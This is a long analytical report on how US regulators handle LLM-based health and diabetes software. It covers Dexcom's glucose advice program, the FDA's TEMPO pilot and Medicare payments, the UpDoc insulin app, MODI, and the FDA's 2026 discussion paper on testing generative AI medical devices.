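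The few published tests of LLMs on CGM data have mostly involved summarising the record, which is easier than advising the patient. In *A case study on using a large language model to analyze continuous glucose monitoring data* (2025), Healey, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten 14-day records typical of type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. The model had to calculate ten standard measures, such as average glucose and the share of time in the target range, and got nine of them right for every record.

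Two clinicians then graded GPT-4's written summaries on five tasks. The average safety score was at least 9.5 out of 10 on every task, and the lowest average for completeness was 7.5. The researchers were most concerned that GPT-4 could prioritize episodes of high and low glucose wrongly. A summary that starts with high readings after dinner and mentions a severe night-time low at the end could harm a patient on insulin, even if every sentence is accurate. The patient might take more insulin in the evening and make the next low worse.

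This study's arithmetic results are encouraging, and current models should calculate at least as well, since GPT-4 is now several generations old. The study is much less informative about Dexcom's advice, because the records were for a different disease, the clinicians judged summaries rather than a conversation, and nobody acted on the summaries. Ten cases are also too few to reveal rare dangerous replies.

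Two errors that models make with other wearable data are likely to matter for glucose too. Lee and colleagues found that models sometimes judged a relationship from general knowledge without checking the person's record. Because sugary food is known to raise glucose, a model might attribute a spike to dessert even if the spike began before the meal. Zhu and colleagues found that small models readily invented causes such as stress. Dexcom's program uses stress as an input, which gives a model more opportunity to make this error.

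A better test would use records from people with prediabetes, people on tablets and people on insulin, with some false lows and missing days added. Clinicians who know each patient's medicines would then judge the advice. Innolitics noted in September 2026 that Dexcom had not published much about the study design behind its program, so outsiders can't tell whether Dexcom has run a test like this.

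### Does the advice lower HbA1c?

Trials have shown that programs with sensors or AI can help people with diabetes or prediabetes, but they have not shown that an LLM's advice on glucose readings lowers HbA1c. The automated app in the Johns Hopkins prediabetes trial almost certainly had no LLM, and its published descriptions mention no glucose sensor.

In a 2025 trial at the Cleveland Clinic, 150 people with type 2 diabetes received either usual care or a program from the company Twin Health. The program used a CGM, other sensors and an AI model that predicted how each person would respond to food. After a year, 71% of people in the program had an HbA1c below 6.5% while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin, compared with 2% of those in usual care. People in the program also had support from human coaches and clinicians, and the trial didn't test the AI separately, so its share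 of this very large effect is unknown.

Dexcom's pilot will have the same difficulty. Suppose the average HbA1c of 1,000 participants falls from 6.1% to 5.9% in a year. If 400 of them started a weight-loss drug that lowered their HbA1c by 0.5 percentage points, the drug alone would explain the fall (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

A trial that randomly switched off only the AI advice for half the users would separate the advice's effect from the drug's. If individual changes in HbA1c have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the trial would need only about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points. The trial should also count episodes of low glucose, because dangerous lows can reduce HbA1c in people taking a sulfonylurea.

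### How TEMPO works

TEMPO is an FDA pilot that lets selected companies offer patients an unauthorised digital health device while they collect evidence about it. The FDA's founding notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (December 2025), ties the pilot to a Medicare payment model called ACCESS, and the FDA's permission covers only care within that model.

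A company must be based in the United States and have a finished device intended for outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision. The device must not pose a potential for serious risk. It also has to address a condition in one of four groups:

- high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats, obesity or overweight around the waist, or prediabetes;
- diabetes, chronic kidney disease, or heart and artery disease caused by fatty deposits;
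- chronic muscle, bone or joint pain;
- depression or anxiety.

The FDA plans to take up to about ten manufacturers in each group. To apply, a company names its device and intended use and states which requirements it wants the FDA to set aside. It doesn't have to send safety data with the application. The FDA then asks selected applicants for more information, including evidence that the device is adequately safe, works as designed and could reasonably be expected to benefit patients, which is a lower standard than proof of benefit.

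The FDA can agree not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation and the rules for testing unapproved devices on people. It may also be able to waive enforcement of its rules on informed consent and institutional review boards (ethics committees). FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that a company can also ask for relief from some quality-system rules, although the agency expects companies to register and list their devices and, generally, to have a compliant quality system during the pilot.

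In return, companies have to collect real-world data (data from ordinary care) and share it with the FDA. The notice suggests that they propose performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months, covering injuries and other adverse events, new risks and progress. But a company may change its software weekly, and if an update made an LLM's advice on low glucose worse, someone would need to notice within days. The company's plan for monitoring between reports therefore matters more than the reports.

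According to The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device*, the care organisation must obtain enhanced consent, which includes telling patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that it will share certain data with the agency. A clear explanation of Dexcom's program would also include the fact that the FDA has not yet evaluated its effectiveness for the uses in the pilot.

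Companies are meant to leave TEMPO by submitting their data and obtaining marketing authorisation, through 510(k) clearance or another route. The FDA may ask for more evidence, and selection for the pilot does not predict approval. A company needs authorisation before it can sell its device for the same purpose outside ACCESS.

The rules for a failed or inconclusive product are much vaguer. Because TEMPO relies on enforcement discretion, the FDA can withdraw its permission, but it has not specified what result would automatically trigger withdrawal or what should happen to patients using the device at that point. This could become a problem if a program shows a small fall in HbA1c that might be due to medicines. The company could argue for another year of data, and patients would keep using an unproven product.

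### Medicare pays for results

Medicare is the US public insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Under its ten-year ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), it makes recurring payments to organisations that manage patients' chronic conditions. Innolitics explains that each care period lasts 12 months and that the final payment depends partly on how many patients reach targets for improving or maintaining their health. ACCESS began in July 2026 with more than 150 organisations.

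Medicare pays the care organisation, so Dexcom has to become one or sign a contract with one. This gives the organisation a reason to drop software that doesn't help, but also to choose patients who will meet their targets easily and to concentrate on what Medicare measures. Average HbA1c could improve while older patients have more falls or low-glucose episodes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, will monitor performance, can remove organisations that don't meet its quality and safety standards, and will publish results adjusted for how ill their patients are. This should help, but CMS will be assessing the organisation's care as a whole and may not detect one bad piece of software.

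### The other three companies

By 21 August 2026, the FDA had selected three more participants. Cadence's HypertensionOS helps doctors and advanced practice nurses start and adjust medicines for adults with stage 2 hypertension within preset safety limits. Cadence excludes patients who are pregnant or have heart failure or several other conditions (Cadence, 2026). Limbic's AI voice agent provides therapy for depression and anxiety by phone, overseen by a clinician. SonderMind's app is for people already receiving therapy or medication for those conditions. MedTech Dive reports that the app is unsuitable for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

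With published exclusions like these, clinicians know what to check before they enrol a patient. Dexcom's entry lists no exclusions. The company may consider its advice too mild to need any, but people with diabetes who take insulin are an obvious group to name, even if only to require closer supervision.

### A sandbox without a fixed end

Supporters see TEMPO as a way to break a deadlock. Insurers want evidence from ordinary care before they pay for a device, but a company can't collect much of it until patients can use the device. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said in the announcement by the FDA (2026) that the pilot would produce evidence needed to ensure that such technologies "truly deliver" for patients. Innolitics makes a similar argument. It describes TEMPO as delaying the burden of evidence without necessarily lowering the final standard, and points out that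 Apple enrolled 2,229 people in the clinical validation study for its hypertension notification. Few small companies could afford that before earning any money. (Innolitics also sells advice to companies that want to join.)

According to The Next Web, the law firm Hogan Lovells calls the arrangement a CMS-linked "side door" because it may let companies promote and sell products that device law would ordinarily keep off the market. The firm also notes that real-world data has been slow to gain a role in device applications. If the FDA later decides it needs a controlled trial of Dexcom's program, thousands of patients could have used the program without their data settling the main question.

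Other lawyers found the TEMPO pilot hard to reconcile with the FDA's other actions. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) called the pilot overdue, but noted that it offered leniency for blood pressure products just after the FDA had warned that uncleared ones had no assurance of safety. The two positions were partly compatible, because TEMPO requires a clinician and data reports, and WHOOP's feature had neither. The oddity since the FDA closed the WHOOP case in June 2026 is that a company that says its product is for disease has to report to the FDA and work with clinicians, while one that gives advice from the same sensor and calls it wellness can sell to anyone.

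In *New FDA digital health pilot same FDA enforcement discretion* (2025), Morgan Lewis doubts that companies gain much from the TEMPO pilot itself, since its benefits lack concrete detail and the FDA could already use enforcement discretion. The article compares TEMPO with PreCert, an earlier FDA pilot for software companies that ended in 2022 with the FDA concluding that it would need new powers from Congress to make such an approach work. TEMPO has an advantage over PreCert because Medicare's payments give companies a reason to take part and care organisations a reason to measure results. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence a company needs to get in.

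TEMPO has most of the features of a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out a product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. It restricts who can use the product, requires a clinician and collects data. A good sandbox also needs a stopping rule. For Dexcom, the FDA could set a date by which the program must show better HbA1c results than the sensor and clinician achieve without it, and a rate of serious low-glucose episodes that would end enrolment at once. These rules would be much easier to agree on before many patients have joined than after companies and clinics have come to depend on the income.

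There is already pressure to expand. In September, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reported that the government was rapidly enlarging the payment model two months after it began, too soon for Dexcom to have followed any patient through a 12-month care period. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in October the American Telemedicine Association's advocacy group, ATA Action, asked the FDA for sandboxes run jointly with the states. Joint sandboxes could bring such products to patients outside Medicare, including younger people with prediabetes, who would benefit longest from preventing diabetes.

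## UpDoc: a cleared insulin product with a language model in it

UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to inject. An insulin dose is treatment, and one that is much too high can leave a person unconscious the same night. Unlike Dexcom's program, which reached patients before the FDA had evaluated whether it works, UpDoc went through premarket review first, and the FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. In its announcement of 25 June 2026, the company, UpDoc (2026), called the app the first cleared software to use "patient-facing large language models".

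UpDoc is available only on prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. The FDA's clearance file (2025) describes a web portal for the doctor, a phone app for the patient, and a cloud program with a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. In the portal, the doctor chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for changing the dose. The doctor also decides what happens if the patient reports symptoms or very high or low glucose. The patient can type, chat or speak, and a glucose meter or CGM can send readings directly.

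### One morning's report

Suppose a woman injects 20 units of glargine, a long-acting insulin, every evening. Her doctor has set a pre-breakfast glucose target of 80 to 130 mg/dL. If three morning readings average above the target, the dose goes up by 2 units, to a maximum of 40. Her last two readings were 148 and 150. The table shows how the software could process what she tells it.

| What she says | What the Conversation Service records | What the Clinical Service does |
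|---|---|---|
| "One fifty-two when I got up" | Glucose: 152 mg/dL | Finds an average of 150, which is above the target |
| "I haven't eaten yet" | Meal: none | Counts the reading as a fasting one |
| "I took my twenty last night" | Dose taken: 20 units | Treats the high readings as a response to the full dose |
| "I feel fine" | Symptoms: none | Allows an increase, to 22 units |

The FDA's file names the two services but doesn't describe in detail how they exchange data. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers a likely design from the file and UpDoc's patents. In that design, the LLM converts free speech into a fixed set of entries, and conventional code applies the doctor's rules to them.

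The LLM can't change the target, the size of the step or the maximum dose. If the woman asks for 30 units because her sister takes 30, the rules still give 22. The same entries produce the same dose every time, unlike the heart grades Geoffrey Fowler got from ChatGPT. By default, a single change can't exceed 20%, or 4 units in her case, but her doctor can adjust this limit.

The software can raise the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and can lower it daily. Repeated decreases prompt a review by the doctor. Lowering doses faster than raising them makes sense because too much insulin can cause harm within hours, while slightly too little usually causes harm over years.

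UpDoc records symptoms without diagnosing them. If the woman mentioned shaking and sweating in the night and her doctor's rules covered those symptoms, the software could lower the dose, or lock and tell her to seek medical attention. It always locks if the rules don't cover a symptom. The LLM therefore has to record chest pain but doesn't have to judge whether it is serious.

### How the FDA compared it with an older calculator

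A company that wants 510(k) clearance chooses an older device, called the predicate, to compare with its own. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness, and testing must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin calculator. *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service* (Caffrey, 2019) reports that d-Nav's phone app was sending dose recommendations directly to patients by 2019. Both products calculate the next dose from recent glucose readings and a doctor's prescription. UpDoc also records symptoms and accepts speech and chat, while d-Nav's patients use a keypad. The FDA found the products substantially equivalent despite these differences. Both are drug-dose calculators, which the FDA regulates under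 a rule titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator".

UpDoc submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and usability studies. The file's section on clinical testing reads, in full, "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* assigns the software a "major level of concern", meaning that its failure could kill or seriously injure someone. It reports that patients and clinicians with varied experience could operate UpDoc without errors that might compromise safety, but it doesn't give the number of participants or how often the Conversation Service recorded a spoken glucose value correctly. UpDoc may have given the FDA these figures, but doctors deciding whether to prescribe the app can't find them in the summary.

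The clearance of the predicate, d-Nav, had a similar gap. Innolitics' *d-Nav System* lists software, cybersecurity and usability testing but no clinical trial data. However, in a randomised trial published in *The Lancet* in 2019, Bergenstal and colleagues found that HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage points over six months in people who used d-Nav with professional support, and by 0.3 points in people who had support alone. This is good evidence that fixed rules can adjust insulin well, but it doesn't show whether an LLM collects the facts correctly.

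The clearance also covers a plan for changes that UpDoc can make without a new submission: adding languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, connecting new sensors, changing symptom definitions and supporting carbohydrate counting. The FDA requires every change to keep the dosing deterministic, so that the same entries always give the same dose. Data imported from another source must exactly match the values a patient would have entered by hand. A new language would still need its own test of spoken numbers, because different words sound alike in each language.

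The published plan doesn't list replacing the LLM, so UpDoc would have to assess whether a new model requires another submission. Outsiders might not notice the change, because the FDA's documents don't name the current model. Innolitics cites reporting from 2024 that the company used several LLMs, including GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, both now old.

Once its product is on sale, UpDoc has duties that the FDA doesn't enforce for wellness products. It must run a quality system with procedures for correcting faults, and it must report serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the agency.

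### The trial behind the company

UpDoc's announcement mentions a "landmark clinical trial" that its founders led at Stanford. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of a program on an Amazon smart speaker that used Alexa and fixed rules, with no LLM. Sharif Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive. The FDA's file doesn't cite the trial as evidence for the app.

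The researchers randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to use the speaker or receive usual care for eight weeks. Those with the speaker reported their glucose and insulin in a daily conversation of about two minutes.

| Result over eight weeks | Speaker (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached good glucose control | 13 people | 4 people |
| Average change in fasting glucose | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
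| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low glucose | 11 | 10 |

The speaker probably worked because it changed doses more often. Clinicians typically adjust insulin at visits three to six months apart, and most patients who take it never reach their glucose target. The need for more frequent adjustment is the strongest argument for a product like UpDoc, and that argument doesn't depend on the LLM.

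The size of the benefit is uncertain. Nayak and colleagues note that glucose rose in the usual-care group, which may have made the speaker look better than it was, and that patients reported almost all the data themselves. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, but with only 16 users, the true rate over eight weeks could be as high as about one in six. Clinicians had to change the speaker's instructions for 4 of the 16 users, so a protocol that suits a patient at first may need changing within weeks.

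### Has the FDA authorised generative AI?

In September 2026, Grace Davis Jamison, a US health department spokesperson, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no "generative AI-enabled device". LLMs are a form of generative AI, so her statement appears to contradict UpDoc's announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also found no sign that the FDA had authorised a generative AI device.

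The two descriptions probably differ because the FDA and UpDoc count different things. In a paper for one of its advisory committees, the FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" for a device in which generative AI is integral, whereas UpDoc counts any cleared product in which patients talk to an LLM. The central medical function of UpDoc's product is to calculate a dose, which it does without generative AI. A patient could enter every value on a keypad and get the same dose, so the FDA can reasonably regard the LLM as a way of entering data.

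This explanation is an inference, because the FDA's two documents on UpDoc describe a Conversation Service but never mention an LLM or generative AI. Innolitics initially wondered whether the June announcement referred to a newer clearance, but that wouldn't resolve the conflict, since a clearance announced in June would also have preceded the spokesperson's statement. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a comment by the law firm Steptoe, treats the December clearance as the one the company announced.

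The FDA has cleared a dose calculator that people can talk to. It has not endorsed an LLM's medical judgement, though a patient who sees "FDA-cleared" might assume so. This is true even if one counts the Conversation Service as part of the cleared device, or considers the LLM integral for a patient who only ever speaks to the app.

UpDoc's marketing also goes further than its clearance, which covers insulin instructions for type 2 diabetes. The company's announcement describes a platform that adjusts medications, helps arrange laboratory tests and coordinates care. Steptoe expects each later product to let the model make slightly more of the decision. The rules that made UpDoc easy to compare with d-Nav would then cover less of what the product does.

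### MODI: more autonomy without a chatbot

An insulin app can act with little supervision even without an LLM. In September 2026, the FDA cleared MODI, an app from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. According to *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026), the app calculates doses from CGM readings and the injections patients log, and sends its recommendations directly to them. A doctor has to prescribe the app, but doesn't have to configure the dosing or approve each change. In an earlier DreaMed product, described by Innolitics, a physician could approve, reject or change the recommendations before they reached the patient.

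MODI probably doesn't have an LLM. Pennic and The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* both describe an algorithm but mention no LLM, and DreaMed doesn't mention one in its announcement of trial results or its trial registration.

| | UpDoc | MODI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the dosing rules | The patient's doctor | The maker's algorithm |
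| Source of glucose data | Patient's report, meter or CGM | CGM |
| Role of an LLM | Conversation, according to the company | None mentioned |
| Closest published trial | Randomised trial of a forerunner without an LLM | Study at one hospital in Slovenia |

DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed’s MODI Dose Guidance Solution (DGS) Demonstrates Glycemic Safety and Improved Control* (2026) summarises the Slovenian study. Average HbA1c fell by 0.38 percentage points, and by 0.88 points in people who started above 8%. Time in the target glucose range rose by 7.5 percentage points among participants who started below 70%. Clinically significant low glucose stayed rare, and there were no serious adverse events related to the device. The announcement gives neither the number of participants nor any results from a comparison group.

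Some of this improvement would probably have happened without MODI. UVA School of Medicine's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised trial of another CGM-based algorithm in 30 people over 16 weeks. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% in the group using the algorithm. In the group without the algorithm, it rose from 50.2% to 55.3%, a gain two-thirds as large as the one DreaMed reported. The trial supports the general approach but did not test MODI.

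A larger MODI trial won't settle the matter either. DreaMed Diabetes' *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes* describes a 13-week study of a planned 102 people, all of whom use the app. The study was still enrolling in 2026. It can help identify common safety problems, but it excludes people who have had more than one severe low-glucose episode in the past six months. They are among those most likely to be harmed by a wrong dose.

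Patients also have to accept the doses. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in type 1 diabetes in which people accepted 78.7% of the mealtime doses recommended by an adaptive system and 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator. The adaptive system didn't improve their time in range. An LLM might increase acceptance by explaining why a dose has changed, but a persuasive explanation would also make patients more likely to follow a wrong dose.

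### What can go wrong when the rules are right

UpDoc's rules prevent the LLM from inventing a dose, as long as the number reaches the patient unchanged. Innolitics argues the main remaining risk is that the LLM passes on the wrong facts.

Suppose the woman's readings have improved to 115, 116 and 118, for an average of 116. If the Conversation Service interprets "one eighteen" as "one eighty", the average becomes 137 and the rules add 2 units that she doesn't need. A single error of this size would probably do little harm, but a system that regularly made such errors with one accent could keep raising the dose. Under a protocol that added 20% each time, four increases would double it (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), which could happen in less than two weeks if the doctor's maximum allowed it.

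It would be more dangerous if the software recorded a low reading as high. The woman might say, "I checked at one, fifty-eight," meaning that her glucose was 58 at one in the morning. She would need sugar immediately, but the software might record 158, which would count as high.

Even a low error rate would affect many patients. If each person reports two numbers a day and the service records 99.5% of them correctly, 43% of patients will have at least one wrong entry within eight weeks (1 − 0.995¹¹² = 0.43). Most of these errors would be harmless, so developers should count the ones that change a dose or hide a low reading. The test recordings should include different accents, background noise and people who correct themselves mid-sentence.

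The app can prevent many mistakes by repeating each number and asking the patient to confirm it, or by asking again when a value differs sharply from recent ones. Taking readings directly from a meter or CGM avoids mishearing, though a CGM can still give a false low if the wearer sleeps on it. A connected sensor also doesn't detect whether the woman took her insulin. If she forgets two injections but says she took them, her high readings will suggest that her dose is too low. The rules will raise it, and her glucose could drop too far when she starts injecting regularly again.

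The lock can't respond to a symptom that nobody reports. Bean and colleagues found that people often left out important symptoms when talking to chatbots, and beta-blockers can hide the early signs of low glucose. Unlike a keypad, an LLM can ask a follow-up question when someone says they feel "a bit off", but it could also record that answer as no symptoms. Locking too often could also make patients report less. If a patient mentions a sore knee and the app stops her dose instructions and sends her to a doctor, she may say she feels fine the next time.

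The inputs listed in the FDA's file also leave out important facts such as new medicines and kidney function. Steroid tablets such as prednisone raise glucose, so the rules could increase a patient's insulin during a two-week course and leave her on too high a dose when it ends. DreaMed's larger trial excludes people who take steroids. In ordinary use, either the doctor must notice the prescription and change the plan, or the patient must mention it and the software must pass it on.

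The dose can also change on the way back to the patient. If the Clinical Service calculates 22 units and the LLM writes its own sentence around that number, the sentence could contain 32 instead, or added advice about skipping dinner. A safer design would display the dose in fixed text taken directly from the Clinical Service and read the same words aloud. The FDA's documents don't specify how UpDoc communicates the dose.

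Existing test methods suit only part of such a product. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's view that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not work for generative AI. A tester can check the Clinical Service at every threshold in a doctor's plan, but cannot test everything a patient might say to the Conversation Service.

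## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked the public how it should regulate medical software that accepts almost any sentence and may give different answers to the same one. Its 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes 26 questions and covers how to rate a device's risk, what its maker should show before sale, and how to monitor it afterwards. Comments were open until 19 October.

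The paper has no legal force. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and doesn't set out what evidence companies should submit. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal powers it would need. Formal guidance could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and the main guidance documents followed several years later.

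The FDA doesn't settle which products are devices either, though it acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now spreading through health care may fall outside its device oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a device. The paper therefore doesn't change the status of a sleep coach sold as a general wellness product, but it could influence later decisions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the paper's risk chart is probably a hint about where the FDA will draw the limits of enforcement discretion. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to reconsider if they have treated their AI tools as outside the FDA's reach.

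### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests rating each function of a product separately on two axes. One axis measures how far the function directs or takes action. Information that points to no particular action, such as a score for someone's future risk of a heart attack, ranks low. Information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care, ranks higher. Software that acts, for example by prescribing a medicine, ranks higher still, especially if no health professional supervises it.

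The other axis measures how serious the harm could be if someone relies on a wrong output. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two more of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high, although the software only gives information in both cases.

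Makers can't lower a function's rating just by softening its language. The FDA treats a reply as more directive the more specific and personal it is, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make a reply less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The current wellness policy, by contrast, depends heavily on wording.

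The table applies the two axes to four wearable functions. The placements are illustrations, not FDA decisions.

| Function | How far it directs or takes action | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Summary stating that the user slept 40 minutes less than usual | Gives information without directing action | Limited |
| Weekly running plan for a person with heart disease | Directs action | Severe |
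| Warning to seek care for a fast, irregular pulse | Directs action | Severe if the warning fails to appear, usually limited if it is false |
| Insulin pump that changes the dose without approval | Acts on its own | Severe |

The sleep summary ranks lowest because a wrong figure rarely leads to anything dangerous. But the FDA is considering a higher consequence rating for functions that measure something or process a signal, because users often can't check results such as how much deep sleep they had.

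The running plan directs action because it tells one person what to do on particular days. It might give a healthy person sore legs but cause a dangerous heart rhythm in someone with unstable heart failure. A maker therefore can't rate the plan from its text alone, and has to consider how often the coach will fail to find out about such an illness.

The FDA wants to count both missed and false warnings. A missed warning can delay urgent treatment, while repeated false warnings cause anxiety and unnecessary care and make people less likely to trust the next one.

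The pump acts on its own because nobody approves the new dose. If a doctor had to approve each change, the function would move down one position. UpDoc's dose instructions would count as information that directs action, because the patient still gives the injection.

A function's position can also change during a conversation. A user might ask why she slept badly, mention that she takes a water tablet in the evening, and ask whether the tablet could be waking her. If the coach tells her to skip tonight's dose, the conversation has moved from a sleep summary to treatment advice within three messages. The FDA is therefore considering assessing whole conversations like those users are likely to have.

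In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) compares the two axes with an established engineering standard that rates the probability and severity of harm. As software becomes more independent, people have fewer chances to stop a mistake, so harm becomes more likely. The comparison is useful for reading the chart, which leaves out how often the software makes mistakes. Only testing can show that. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't specified how much scrutiny each part of the chart would bring, or how the chart relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

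### Why patients add risk

The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than the same functions for health professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable. It raises a similar question about generalist doctors who use software meant for specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this concern to the independent-review condition in the exemption for doctors' software.

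The number of dangerous mistakes that go unnoticed depends on who reads an AI coach's replies. To use invented rates, if 1% of replies contain a dangerous mistake, 10,000 replies contain 100 of them. If doctors would notice 90 of these and patients only 30, doctors would miss 10 and patients would miss 70. Google's tests of its research agent are consistent with this, since expert raters saw much larger differences in quality than ordinary users did.

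Innolitics reports that the FDA may account for patients' lack of training by moving patient-facing functions up the consequences axis. Treating it as a matter of probability would make more sense, because a lack of training makes it more likely that nobody stops an error, but doesn't make a resulting fall or heart attack worse. It also makes software that directs action more like software that acts. If a patient follows every dose instruction without question, they add little protection.

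Patients know some things that a doctor reading their record may not. The man recovering from COVID corrected his sleep coach when it suggested a walk. A good product would show users the facts behind its advice, such as "You take no heart medicines", and ask them to confirm.

### Why nobody can test every input

Testers can check fixed rules like UpDoc's by trying a few values on each side of every threshold, but an LLM has no such thresholds. It may answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on a slightly different one, as happened when two people in Bean and colleagues' study described the same brain bleed.

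There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. Ten facts about a user, such as age group, kidney function and recent sleep, with five possible values each, give 5¹⁰ or about 9.8 million combinations, even if the wording of the question stays the same. The FDA concludes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

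A single input can require many tests, because the output varies. If a coach gives a dangerous answer to a particular question once in 50 attempts, one test has a 98% chance of missing the problem. A tester would have to ask the question 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once.

The FDA's alternative comes from medical training. Doctors take exams that sample their knowledge rather than cover every patient they might meet, practise under supervision and are reassessed later. RAPS reports that the FDA cites two recent studies that describe generative AI as too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device rules and propose a system of this kind, including public reporting of results.

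The comparison has limits. An examiner can assume that a doctor who answers well also has years of training that the exam didn't cover, but can't assume the same of an LLM. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models' high scores on written cases didn't predict how well people did when they used them. A faulty software update can also reach every user on the same day, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. There is also a legal difficulty, because US states, not the FDA, license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

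### The exam

The proposal includes device benchmarking, which means testing the finished product with well-defined, reusable questions and data before it reaches patients. A maker couldn't rely on the underlying LLM's scores alone, because instructions, data sources, filters and the app's design all change how the product behaves.

The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would choose the ones that fit its product's use and risk. For each element, the table gives an invented example of a test for a wearable coach.

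| FDA's element | A possible test for a wearable coach |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | A user asks for a harder plan and mentions getting breathless when lying flat |
| Staying within its role | A user repeatedly presses a sleep coach to change a blood pressure medicine |
| Expressing uncertainty | A user asks for a trend from a week with four missing nights |
| Clinical knowledge | A user on a beta-blocker asks for a heart-rate zone |
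| Gathering information | A user with diabetes asks for a running plan without mentioning insulin |
| Handling numbers | The record contains a resting pulse of 12 |
| Communication | A user with limited reading skills has to explain the advice in their own words |
| Reliability | Testers ask the same question 150 times, with different wording |
| Performance across groups | Users describe the same symptoms in different dialects |
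| Planning and using tools | The coach's appointment tool returns an error during a booking |

A coach would also lose marks for refusing too much. The FDA suggests that device makers set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance and use graders independent of both themselves and the LLM's developer. These expectations would also apply to LLM graders. Google's automated grader for health advice would have trouble meeting them because Google's own team built it.

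Public tests can also become less useful, because a model may have seen the questions during training (contamination) or all good models may score so highly that the test no longer separates them (saturation). One remedy is for independent organisations to keep secret test sets, and the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could do this or carry out some of the testing themselves. Independent testing would also make it harder for a company to report only its best results, as long as the tester publishes failures too.

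Lenz identifies a more basic gap, which is that the FDA discusses how to measure performance but not how a maker should derive its pass marks from the design of a product whose outputs vary. For example, a pass mark of 95% means little until someone decides whether the other 5% may include missed cases of heart failure.

### Supervised practice

A product that passes its exam may still fail with real users, so the FDA proposes a further step, called clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure:

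- In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the product on data from real patients whose care is already over.
- In a shadow deployment, the product produces advice during live care, but the advice doesn't affect that care.
- In standardised patient interactions, trained actors talk to the product.
- In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge its output on real cases.
- In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, researchers follow patients who use the product.

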